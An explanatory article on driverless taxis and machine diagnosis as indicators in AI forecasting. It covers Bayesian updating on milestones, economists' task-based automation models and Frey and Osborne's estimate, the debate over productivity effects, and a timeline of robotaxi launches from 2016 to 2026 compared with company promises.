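# Driverless Cars and Machine Diagnosis as Indicators in AI Forecasting

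## How a milestone can count as evidence about the future of AI

In AI forecasting, a milestone is a specific, observable achievement by an AI system, such as a public taxi service with no driver in the car. Some milestones also serve as indicators, which means people treat their arrival, or their failure to arrive, as evidence about a larger unsettled question. Since the early 2000s, economists, forecasters and AI researchers have relied especially on two achievements, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver and machines that diagnose patients. The larger question has usually been when, if ever, AI will change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did ("transformative AI"), or when machines will do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do ("human-level AI").

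Forecasts about questions of that size are hard to check. Nobody can disprove the claim that AI will transform the economy by 2050 until that year, and perhaps not even then, because the two sides will probably disagree about what "transform" meant. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, note that feedback on the accuracy of extreme-risk forecasts comes slowly and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had earlier helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question has an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute once a set date has passed. Policymakers want to know about the stability of the eurozone or the intentions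 of a foreign leader, but forecasts about those can't be scored. Forecasts of Spanish bond yields can be, but the yields bear only a little on the fate of the eurozone.

Forecasters usually approach a distant question by forecasting something nearer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, illustrates this with climate change. We may not know until 2100 whether climate change will have killed or displaced more than two billion people by then, but we will know the average global temperature in 2040 much sooner, and it would remove some of the uncertainty about 2100. Driverless taxis and diagnostic machines play the same role in arguments about AI as the 2040 temperature does in this example.

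Driving and diagnosis suit this role partly because both are skilled work, expensive when people do it, and familiar enough that an audience with no knowledge of AI can picture the change. Canon (2017), for example, uses taxi drivers and long-haul truckers to illustrate workers whose livelihoods automation might erase. Mistakes in either job can kill, so people are unlikely to hand the job to a machine casually. Both also seem to offer a visible moment of deployment, the day the driver leaves the seat or the day a patient gets a diagnosis that no doctor made. That moment is much clearer for cars, since software can flag suspicious scans for a radiologist for years without there being any one day on which it became the diagnostician. By 2016 the pairing was familiar enough for Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get*, to group driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas with a contest between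 "Watson MD", a medical version of IBM's Watson system, and the best human diagnostician under the larger question of whether AI is driving a fourth industrial revolution.

### What exactly has to happen

A phrase like "driverless cars in Las Vegas" needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened, before it can be a forecast. Good Judgment (2018), the forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's project, asked its forecasters how many manufacturers would hold permits for driverless testing of autonomous vehicles in California as of 1 July 2018. The question was well made because it specified a date, a place and a thing to count, so the answer, zero, was indisputable. However, it covered only permits, which are some distance from a working taxi service and much further from a transformed economy.

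Much of the confusion about AI milestones comes from failing to distinguish capability, deployment and diffusion. Capability is what a system can do in tests. Deployment is its use in a real service, and diffusion is the spread of that use through an economy. A program that names the right disease in written case histories has shown a capability. A clinic that relies on the program for its patients has deployed it, and diffusion would mean that most clinics do so. In the discussion at Tetlock's class, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed to a scale that covers part of this distinction, the technology readiness levels that NASA devised to replace vague talk about how good a technology was. Its ten or so steps, as Brooks recalled them, run from a demonstration in the laboratory, through a demonstration in the field, to use on an actual mission. The scale stops at deployment, which makes sense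 for a space agency because a spacecraft part has done its job once it has flown. Claims about economic transformation, however, are about diffusion, and a first driverless taxi ride is rather weak evidence for that.

The standard vocabulary for driverless cars comes from SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives or supervises all the time, even if the car steers and brakes by itself. One aim of the 2021 edition, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), was to make clear that these levels are not autonomous. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request.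 A Level 4 system needs no such person but works only within limits, such as certain districts or weather. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

So the boundary that matters for a driverless taxi is between Levels 3 and 4. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer language about this boundary among the main changes in the new edition, along with new terms for remote support. The level alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone is in the car, however, because it describes what engineers designed the system to do. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a safety driver, an employee who can take over, sits at the wheel. Here, a driverless taxi means one that carries members of the public with no driver or safety driver on board. Staff elsewhere may still assist remotely by answering the car's queries or suggesting what it should do.

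### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose the milestone arrives, and the criteria leave no doubt that it has. How far should that move anyone's opinion about the larger question? The standard tool is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient form for this purpose uses odds. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article by a CIA analyst about research that the agency sponsored on the method, writes it as

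R = P × L

where P is the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's example an analyst learns that a foreign power has moved troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2, and the odds on war double, whatever they were before.

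Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to an AI transformation by some date. She thinks driverless taxis have an 80% chance of running in several cities by some earlier date if the transformation is coming, and a 50% chance if it is not. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them or could.

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio for the arrival of the taxis is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The revised odds are 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, which is a probability of 0.40 / 1.40, or about 29%.

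If the deadline passes with no taxis, she uses the probabilities of that outcome, which are 0.2 if the transformation is coming and 0.5 if it is not. Their ratio is 0.4, so the revised odds are 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and the probability falls to 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9%.

The taxis' arrival raises her estimate by nine points, and their absence lowers it by eleven. Absence moves her further because it was slightly less likely. By her own numbers, the taxis had a 56% chance of arriving (0.2 × 0.8 plus 0.8 × 0.5), and the less likely outcome has to change her estimate more. In practice, people tend to neglect the evidence from absence. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the book he wrote for CIA analysts, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue was a dog that did not bark. It recommends asking of every hypothesis what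 one should expect to see, or not see, if it were true. Applying this to an indicator requires a deadline, because without one, a driverless taxi can always be two years away and never count as absent.

An obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Zlotnick had heard it from critics inside intelligence analysis, who said analysts would never agree on the exact figure for a piece of evidence. He reports the Bayesian reply that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less visibly. That seems right, but the method still doesn't improve a guess about driverless taxis. It does make the forecaster consider how likely the taxis would be if no transformation were coming, which is easy to overlook.

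A second indicator can multiply the odds again. If machine diagnosis also had a ratio of 1.6, and both milestones arrived, the forecaster's 20% would rise to about 39%. This is the appeal of question clusters, the sets of small questions that Tetlock proposed as evidence on one large question. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, whichever answer to the large question the forecaster assumes, the arrival of one milestone does not make the other more likely. Driving and diagnosis may not meet this condition. If both depend on the same advance in image recognition, the second success adds less evidence than the first, and 39% is too high.

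### How an indicator fails

A milestone most often fails as evidence because it was likely whichever hypothesis is true. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but helps a doctor very little in deciding which illness it is. The table shows what happens to the same 20% under different assumptions about the milestone.

| Probability of the milestone if a transformation is coming | Probability if it is not | Forecast after arrival | Forecast after absence |
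|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 56% | 19% |

In the second row, the forecaster has changed one number. She now thinks driverless taxis would probably come even without a wider transformation, so their arrival changes her estimate by only one point. The third row describes a rarer milestone that would nearly triple her estimate. By her own numbers, though, it has less than a 4% chance of happening, so she will most likely wait for years and learn almost nothing. A useful indicator has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to change the forecast substantially if it does. McCaslin and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call value of information.

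The 0.5 in the first row combines two cases, because "no transformation" covers both a world in which AI research stalls and a world in which engineers, with enough money and time, get machines to do particular jobs very well while the rest of the economy carries on much as before. Suppose each of these worlds has a probability of 40%, and the probability of the taxis arriving is 0.2 in the stalled world and 0.8 in the world of narrow successes. The average is still 0.5, and the taxis' arrival still raises the probability of the transformation from 20% to 29%. But it also raises the probability of the world of narrow successes from 40% to 57%, so that world remains twice as probable as the transformation. Both gains come from the stalled world, which falls from 40% to 14%. A forecaster who had already ruled out stagnation would therefore have no reason to change the probability of the transformation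 when the taxis arrived.

Zlotnick describes the same problem in the days before an invasion. By the time troops move, warnings and propaganda have usually persuaded the analyst that the only alternative to invasion is extreme pressure just short of it. Troop movements are nearly as likely under that alternative as under invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the movements barely change the analyst's estimate, even if they look damning in retrospect. An indicator can likewise become weaker evidence between the year someone picks it and the year it occurs.

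Loose criteria cause a different problem. On Tetlock's slide, "Watson MD" against the best diagnostician specifies no set of patients, no diseases and no judge, and a "driverless" Uber might or might not have an engineer in the front seat. That is fine for a slide, but a forecast needs more precision. If a staged demonstration counts, the milestone becomes easier to reach in a world where little is changing, and the forecaster has moved from the first row of the table to the second without noticing. If she leaves the criteria open, each side can decide afterwards whether the event happened, and it will not change anyone's mind. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, count ambiguous questions among the weaknesses of surveys that ask AI experts when future achievements will happen. Writing precise questions is laborious. For each draft, the question writers who worked with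 McCaslin and colleagues had to imagine cases in which the wording would produce a "yes" that missed the point, and cases in which it would produce a mistaken "no".

Precise wording does not help if the milestone comes too late. Most people want an indicator so that they can prepare, but Cremer and Whittlestone point out that policymakers find it hard to foresee a technology's effects before deployment, and that it may be too late to shape them afterward. A driverless taxi service is the last step of a long development. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch for early capabilities on which many later ones depend, which they call "canaries", a word the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had also used for his own list of warning signs. Which dates are too late depends on the forecaster. McCaslin and colleagues first asked their experts for signs that might appear by 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon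 had to let them choose their own years because those dates were poorly suited to people who expected rapid progress.

Finally, a milestone may depend more on regulation and cost than on AI. A taxi service needs a permit, insurance and a price that passengers will pay. A diagnostic system needs approval, a hospital willing to buy it and someone to accept liability for its errors. Karger and colleagues warn that short-run questions help only if the events in them are actual precursors of the outcome at issue, and it is doubtful that a city council's vote on taxi permits is a precursor of anything in AI research. Suppose there is a 30% chance that regulators block the taxis, whether or not a transformation is coming. The two probabilities in the worked example then fall from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.56 and 0.35. Their ratio is still 1.6, so the taxis' arrival still raises the forecaster's probability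 of a transformation to 29%. Their absence now lowers it only to 14%, instead of 9%, because regulators may have blocked them. Subsidies can instead make arrival weaker evidence. A company willing to lose money on every ride can open a service well before the technology pays for itself, which makes the taxis more likely even without a transformation.

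## Why economists read driverless cars and Watson as signs of economic change

Driving and diagnosis first interested economists as examples of what computers could not do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, wanted to explain why American industries that adopted computers also came to employ more college graduates. They broke jobs into tasks and asked which tasks a computer could take over. They defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them as code. This is common because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". A bookkeeper's sums are routine, but steering a car through city traffic is nonroutine, even though most adults manage it easily, because nobody can state the rules by which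 a driver sees and reacts.

Autor and colleagues then divided tasks a second way, into manual work and work with information, which gave them four groups and a prediction for each.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive tasks | Calculation, record-keeping, repetitive customer service: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers make workers more productive |
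| Manual tasks | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Truck driving, janitorial work: computers do little of either |

The theory predicted that computers would help doctors diagnose patients but have little effect on truck drivers. Later writers tended to merge these into a single prediction that machines could do neither job. This made the theory easier to refute than it should have been.

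The formal version is a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces from its inputs:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, a unit of computing replaces a unit of routine labour, so pay for routine work has to fall as computers get cheaper. Nonroutine labour multiplies the rest, so cheap computing makes it more valuable. Suppose β is 0.5 and both R + C and N are 100. Output is then 100. If cheaper computers raise R + C to 144, output rises to 120 with the same amount of nonroutine labour, so each unit of that labour yields 20% more. Autor and colleagues applied the equation mainly to the other three groups, because they thought computers had little effect on nonroutine manual work such as truck driving.

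The theory fitted past changes in employment fairly well. Autor and colleagues used official descriptions of the tasks in each occupation to score American employment from 1960 to 1998 against the 1960 distribution of tasks. The average score for nonroutine interactive work rose from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, while routine work with information fell to the 44th. They estimated that the shift in tasks accounted for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. That record made the theory seem a reasonable guide to which jobs were safe, as long as the line between routine and nonroutine work did not move.

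In "Why People Still Matter", a chapter of their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane illustrated the line with the example of a driver turning left against oncoming traffic. The driver has to weigh so many factors, they wrote, that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

### What the cars and Watson refuted

In October 2005, several driverless vehicles finished a long desert race organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Five years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves on public roads. In early 2011, IBM's Watson, a system that answered questions posed in ordinary English, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

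The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee emphasized driverless cars and Watson in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and used the same examples in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). According to Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), the examples in the earlier book were striking because they showed that automation was no longer confined to routine factory work. If a computer could drive, a job was no longer protected just because its rules were hard to write down, and a great many jobs had no other protection.

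By Bayes' rule, the arrival of a car that handles city traffic within ten years is strong evidence that the line drawn in 2003 was not a lasting limit. The likelihood ratio is large because such a car was very unlikely if the limit was lasting, but quite possible if the line merely described the software of the time. The car is much weaker evidence about how fast most jobs will change, since they could still change slowly without that limit.

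The strength of this evidence also depends on the car. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, Susskind (2018) counts the appearance of "a type of driverless car" two years after the 2003 paper as a refutation of it, though he acknowledges in a footnote, crediting Frank Levy, that the early cars had a low level of autonomy. The desert course had no left turns across city traffic. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this kind of success in a footnote citing Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility in the machine. Google's cars were a much better test because they drove among other people's cars, although with a safety driver at the wheel.

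Watson's win was even less relevant to the claim it supposedly refuted. A quiz clue has one agreed answer, usually already written down, whereas a patient may describe the symptoms badly and need an examination before anyone knows which question to ask. Watson did show that software could get useful answers from a large body of loosely organised text, of which medicine has plenty.

The 2003 paper was also more careful than its critics suggest. It said that nonroutine tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and it mentioned neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part. The word "yet" makes the prediction hard to refute, but it also makes it a poor guide to which jobs are safe.

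Economists disagreed about why the line had moved, and the answer determines how much else we can infer from a driverless car. David Autor's later papers, as Susskind quotes them, keep the original theory but revise its application. On this view, machine learning uses examples to infer the rules that people follow but cannot state, so some tasks thought to be nonroutine were routine after all. Susskind replies that the machines often follow rules quite unlike ours. His medical example is a Stanford system that classified photographs of skin lesions as accurately as dermatologists did, by finding patterns in 129,450 earlier cases. He argues that there is no reason to suppose those patterns match what goes on in a dermatologist's head. His other example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which won a game against Lee Sedol after playing a move that human experts had long taught one another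 to avoid.

Susskind seems to be right that software can find its own rules instead of recovering the ones people follow. If so, it isn't limited by how people do a task or by whether they follow a learnable rule, and the driverless car is a sign of something broader. But machine learning is only part of the explanation. Engineers also changed the task, which Autor's later papers treat as a second route to automation. Frey and Osborne describe how Google's detailed three-dimensional maps of the road network greatly simplified navigation, and how Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, avoided a hard problem in machine vision by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. Where success came from this kind of preparation, it is weak evidence about jobs in places that haven't been prepared.

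Susskind's list of refutations also mixes capability with deployment. The skin-lesion system had matched dermatologists on photographs, which is a capability. The restaurant chains on the list, Chili's and Applebee's, had announced the installation of 100,000 tablets so that customers could order and pay without a waiter. That is closer to deployment, but the restaurants had moved this work to the customer, and the tablets did no part of a waiter's job that would have been hard to program in 2003.

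### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Brynjolfsson and McAfee had argued from examples. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist, both at Oxford, tried to count the jobs at risk of automation. Their estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk became the best-known number in the debate.

They first changed the production function, replacing routine and nonroutine labour with labour that is susceptible to automation and labour that is not. They argued that, with enough data, it was already technically possible to automate almost any task outside three "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Driving and diagnosis, which had counted as nonroutine under the old theory, could now count as susceptible to automation.

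Frey and Osborne then went through the official task descriptions for 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. They marked an occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do every one of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about.

To extend these labels to all 702 occupations in their data, they used nine measures from O\*NET, a US government database that rates what each occupation requires. Three represented manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two represented creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four represented social skills (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier then estimated, from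 these nine numbers alone, the probability that each occupation was automatable. Roughly, the model gives an occupation a high probability if most labelled occupations with similar ratings are 1s, and the probability moves towards 50% if no labelled occupations have similar ratings.

Finally, they classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. In 2010, 47% of employment was in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk occupations.

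The entries for individual occupations show how the machinery behaved.

| Occupation | Label given by hand | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Automatable | 0.89 |
| Heavy truck drivers | None | 0.79 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | Automatable | 0.69 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | Automatable | 0.67 |
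| Ambulance drivers and attendants | None | 0.25 |
| Registered nurses | Not automatable | 0.009 |

The researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, including taxi, bus and delivery drivers, and gave all three a 1. Frey and Osborne had just described Google's cars as evidence that transport work would soon be automatable, so the cars probably influenced these labels. The 0.89 for taxi drivers therefore mostly reflects the researchers' own opinion and doesn't independently confirm that taxi driving is automatable.

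Some of the estimates are also odd. The researchers had judged the jobs of delivery and bus drivers fully automatable, but the model put them just below 0.7, so they do not count towards the 47%. It gave waiters 0.94, although the researchers had judged that job not automatable. Frey and Osborne treat their labels as noisy and regard such disagreements as the model correcting likely mistakes. They may be right, but the model's only information about each job is nine ratings, none of which covers sharing a road with cyclists or dealing with a drunk customer.

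Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but it cannot show that they were correct. Frey and Osborne accept that one can judge whether an occupation is truly automatable only once somebody has automated it.

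Frey and Osborne cite Watson as proof that machines were already taking over diagnostic tasks, relying on a magazine article about its use by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where the project later disappointed. Yet they put most healthcare occupations in the low-risk group because the work requires so much social intelligence. In their scheme, a machine that diagnoses takes over only one of a doctor's tasks, while a machine that drives takes over nearly all of a taxi driver's job. Although they criticize the 2003 theory, their prediction for doctors is quite close to the one it makes.

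Frey and Osborne's 47% refers to jobs in occupations they considered potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which from 2013 means between 2023 and 2033. People often repeated the figure as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne say they make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually go. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that automation might create. As a forecast, their claim lacks usable resolution criteria. Changes in the number of drivers would neither confirm nor refute it, because the number could fall for other reasons and people could go on doing a job that is automatable.

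The forecast's order of events is easier to check. Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation in transport, office support and factory production, then a slower period while engineers worked on robot dexterity, and only later a second wave that would reach creative and social work. They gave writers a 0.038 probability of automation. By the time of the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), however, progress in fields such as fine motor skills for robots had fallen well behind progress in generative AI, which produces text and images. The 0.038 may still be right, because it refers to the whole job of a writer. But treating the driverless car as the start of that sequence seems to have been a mistake, since the next advance came in work that Frey and Osborne had expected to be automated late.

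### Would it add much to growth?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, disputed the conclusion on other grounds, and his argument did not depend on the machines failing. In *Is US Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and later writings, he compared recent inventions with those of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine, and concluded that the new ones would add little to growth. The car replaced the horse and changed where people could live and work. Making it driverless is a smaller change, since the passenger gets some time back but makes the same journey at about the same speed.

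Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) were more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, and used drivers as one case for estimating what AI might add to productivity. Their reasoning can be illustrated with round numbers, which are not from the paper. If three workers in every 100 drive for a living, and driverless vehicles allow one to do the work of those three, then 98 workers can produce what 100 did before. Output per worker rises by a factor of 100/98, an increase of 2.0%. If the change takes ten years, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

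This calculation leaves out the workers a driverless fleet needs. If operators hire one technician, cleaner or remote assistant for every five drivers they replace, the net saving is 1.6 workers per 100, and the gain falls to about 0.16 points a year. The calculation also omits the cost of the vehicles and assumes that people travel no more than before, although cheaper rides would presumably lead them to travel more.

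Over long periods, US productivity has usually grown by 1% to 3% a year. An extra 0.2 points a year for a decade would be a very good result for a single technology, but it would not be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so Gordon could accept that estimate without changing his mind. The case for transformation also needs the inference that Brynjolfsson and McAfee drew in 2011, that if driving is automated, much other work will be too. Suppose, as an extreme case that Frey and Osborne did not predict, that machines took over every job in their high-risk group within 20 years and output stayed the same. Then 53 workers would produce what 100 had produced, and output per worker would rise by 89%, or about 3.2% a year. The gap between 0.2 and 3.2 points shows that the economic case depends mostly on automating work other than driving.

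The two sides differ on three factors identified in the National Academies' report: the share of the economy where AI can be applied, the size of the gain in those applications, and the complements and bottlenecks that affect how soon the gain arrives. Gordon's doubts are mainly about the first two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote mostly about the third because they were trying to explain why impressive demonstrations of machine learning had coincided with disappointing productivity figures.

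Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, whose full effects came only after further inventions and changes in how firms worked. A driverless taxi company needs maps, depots, insurance contracts and staff with new skills before it can save much labour. They treat spending on such things as investment in intangible capital, which is valuable but mostly missing from national accounts. They suggest that the stock market may already have priced in some of this value.

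This can even give the productivity figures the wrong sign. If a firm has 100 workers producing 100 units of output and moves five of them to preparing for automation, output drops to 95. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five are building something useful. Years later the firm can produce its 100 units with 90 workers, and measured productivity jumps, but part of that jump is the delayed return on the earlier work.

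The lag argument is plausible, and economic history offers some support for it, but poor productivity figures are to be expected whether AI is an important technology in its investment phase or not very important. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the figures from those years should hardly have changed anyone's view. Because a lag is possible, Gordon's side cannot count them as a victory. But the lag argument, like an indicator, needs a deadline by which productivity should have improved.

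### Slow diffusion and what the data can show

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that caution about dangerous errors will keep AI spreading slowly in safety-critical work, however capable the systems become. This is a stronger claim than that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who expect the delay to end once firms have made the complementary investments.

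American drivers have roughly one fatality for every 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that was exactly as dangerous would still have about a 90% chance of covering its first 10 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance would be very weak evidence that the fleet is safer. To be 95% confident that it is, an observer would need about 300 million miles without a death. A better algorithm doesn't reduce that requirement, and after a substantial software change, it may be unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. Evidence about less serious crashes accumulates faster, but a regulator may reasonably hesitate to infer the death rate from it.

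The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that much of the economy isn't like this. A programmer who uses AI to write code, or an analyst who uses it to draft a report, needs no permit and can check the result before anyone relies on it. Even in medicine, a doctor can ask a chatbot a question long before the hospital buys a diagnostic system. If the largest effects come through work of this kind, or through AI research itself, we could infer little from slow progress in taxis and hospitals about how fast the rest of the economy will change. This is a serious objection to using driving and diagnosis as indicators at all. People chose them partly because mistakes in them can kill, but that danger may also make them among the last fields to adopt capable systems.

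US statistics could in principle settle some of this, but the obvious ones, such as national productivity, are poorly suited to it. Three in every 100 workers are drivers, so replacing one driver in 100 with driverless vehicles would have raised output per worker by about 0.03%. Statisticians routinely revise productivity estimates by more than that, so a good or bad year for US productivity would be no evidence of whether driverless cars were having an effect. Other uses of AI might well contribute to a good year, but so might a recovery in demand, a change in the mix of industries or ordinary investment in equipment. Telling these apart requires data on which firms use AI and how they later fared compared with similar firms that don't.

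The number of people employed as drivers is a more direct measure, but it has similar problems. Truckers make up a large part of the total, and their numbers depend on the amount of freight. Online shopping creates work for delivery drivers whatever happens to taxis. Driverless taxis compete first with ride-hailing drivers, but payroll surveys leave out most of them because they count as self-employed. The national total could therefore rise while driverless taxis were taking work from thousands of people in a few cities, or fall in a freight recession without any automation.

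A fairer test would track drivers' trips and hourly earnings in a city before and after a driverless service opened, and compare them with the same figures in similar cities without one. If earnings fell only in cities with driverless cars, it would be reasonable to blame the cars. But that finding would cover only drivers in those cities, so it would not show that driving is a reliable guide to what will happen in other work.

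The economic benefit of machine diagnosis is harder to measure than that of driverless cars. If a machine helps a doctor find a cancer a year earlier, the patient may live much longer, but the statistics still record a scan and a consultation. Some of the benefit may never appear as output, which is one reason to take seriously the warning from Brynjolfsson and colleagues about what national statistics miss. Anyone who expects machine diagnosis to transform the economy should therefore say beforehand where the effect ought to appear other than in the productivity figures.

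## Driverless taxis with paying passengers, 2016 to 2026

News outlets announced the first driverless taxi in 2016, 2018 and 2020, each time for a different kind of service. In August 2016 nuTonomy, a start-up from MIT, gave free rides to invited passengers in a Singapore business district, with an engineer at the wheel. In December 2018 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, began charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, but its cars still carried safety drivers. Waymo did not open a paid service to the general public with nobody at the wheel until October 2020. Anyone scoring forecasts about driverless taxis, such as those by Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, has to decide which of these events counts.

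The table separates them. "Open to anyone" means anyone within the area and hours of the service, which were often small at first.

| Date | Company and place | What began | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | nuTonomy, Singapore | Free rides for invited passengers | Trial with a safety driver |
| April 2017 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | Free rides for chosen households | Trial with a safety driver |
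| December 2018 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | Fares for a few hundred earlier volunteers | Paid, with a safety driver |
| Late 2019 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | Rides with an empty driver's seat for some volunteers | Driverless, selected riders |
| October 2020 | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs | Driverless service for the general public | Paid, driverless, open to anyone |
| November 2021 | Baidu and Pony.ai, Beijing | Fares in one district | Paid, with a safety driver |
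| February 2022 | Cruise, San Francisco | Free night-time rides for people on a waiting list | Driverless, selected riders |
| June 2022 | Cruise, San Francisco | Fares for the same service | Paid and driverless, with a waiting list |
| August 2022 | Baidu, Wuhan and Chongqing | Daytime service with five cars in each city | Paid, driverless, open to anyone |
| June 2024 | Waymo, San Francisco | End of the waiting list | Paid, driverless, open to anyone |
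| June 2025 | Tesla, Austin | Fares for invited riders, with an employee in the passenger seat | Paid, with a safety monitor |
| September 2025 | Zoox, Las Vegas | Free rides in cars without steering wheels | Driverless and open to anyone, but free |
| January 2026 | Tesla, Austin | First rides with no employee in the car, in a small part of the fleet | Paid and driverless, limited |
| August 2026 | Zoox | First fares | Paid, driverless, open to anyone |

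Waymo needed three and a half years to get from its first trial in Phoenix to an open driverless service there, and almost four more to open San Francisco fully. The first success was therefore a poor guide to how soon the next would follow. Expansion then sped up, from five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 to 15 by October 2026. iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* lists the first five as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

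Chinese services began offering paid driverless rides less than two years after such rides began in Phoenix, but their totals are hard to compare with American ones. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reports that its service, Apollo Go, had a footprint of 30 cities. That count seems to include cities where the cars are still being tested, since the same release describes test drives in London and Hong Kong. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the quarter, less than half of what Waymo drives in the same time.

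### What the companies had promised

Between 2015 and 2020, most of the large companies in this field made promises with dates attached. The table compares some of the best-known promises with what happened. It counts time from the last day of the promised period until the promise was fulfilled, or until the start of December 2026 if it has not been.

| Company and date | Promise | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
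|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | First paid rides with no employee in the car, in part of Austin, in January 2026 | 8 years 1 month |
| Ford, August 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels in a ride service | End of 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Unmet after almost 5 years |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 | Unmet after more than 5 years |
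| GM, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise took its first driverless fares in June 2022 | 2 years 6 months to the first fares; never at scale |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | End of 2022 | About 71,000 paid trips a day in late 2026 | Unmet after almost 4 years |
| Waymo, May 2018 | A driverless service for the public in Phoenix | End of 2018 | October 2020 | 1 year 9 months |
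| Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | 1,507 registered in Texas, its largest market, in November 2026 | Unmet after almost 6 years |

Waymo and GM opened some kind of service about two years later than promised, but Waymo's and Tesla's forecasts of scale were too high by a factor of ten or more. Waymo's trips in late 2026 came to about 7% of the number it had suggested for 2022, and Tesla's Texas register lists about 1,500 cars, compared with the million it had promised. Adding two or three years to the companies' dates would have worked well for predicting when services would open, but badly for predicting how large they would become.

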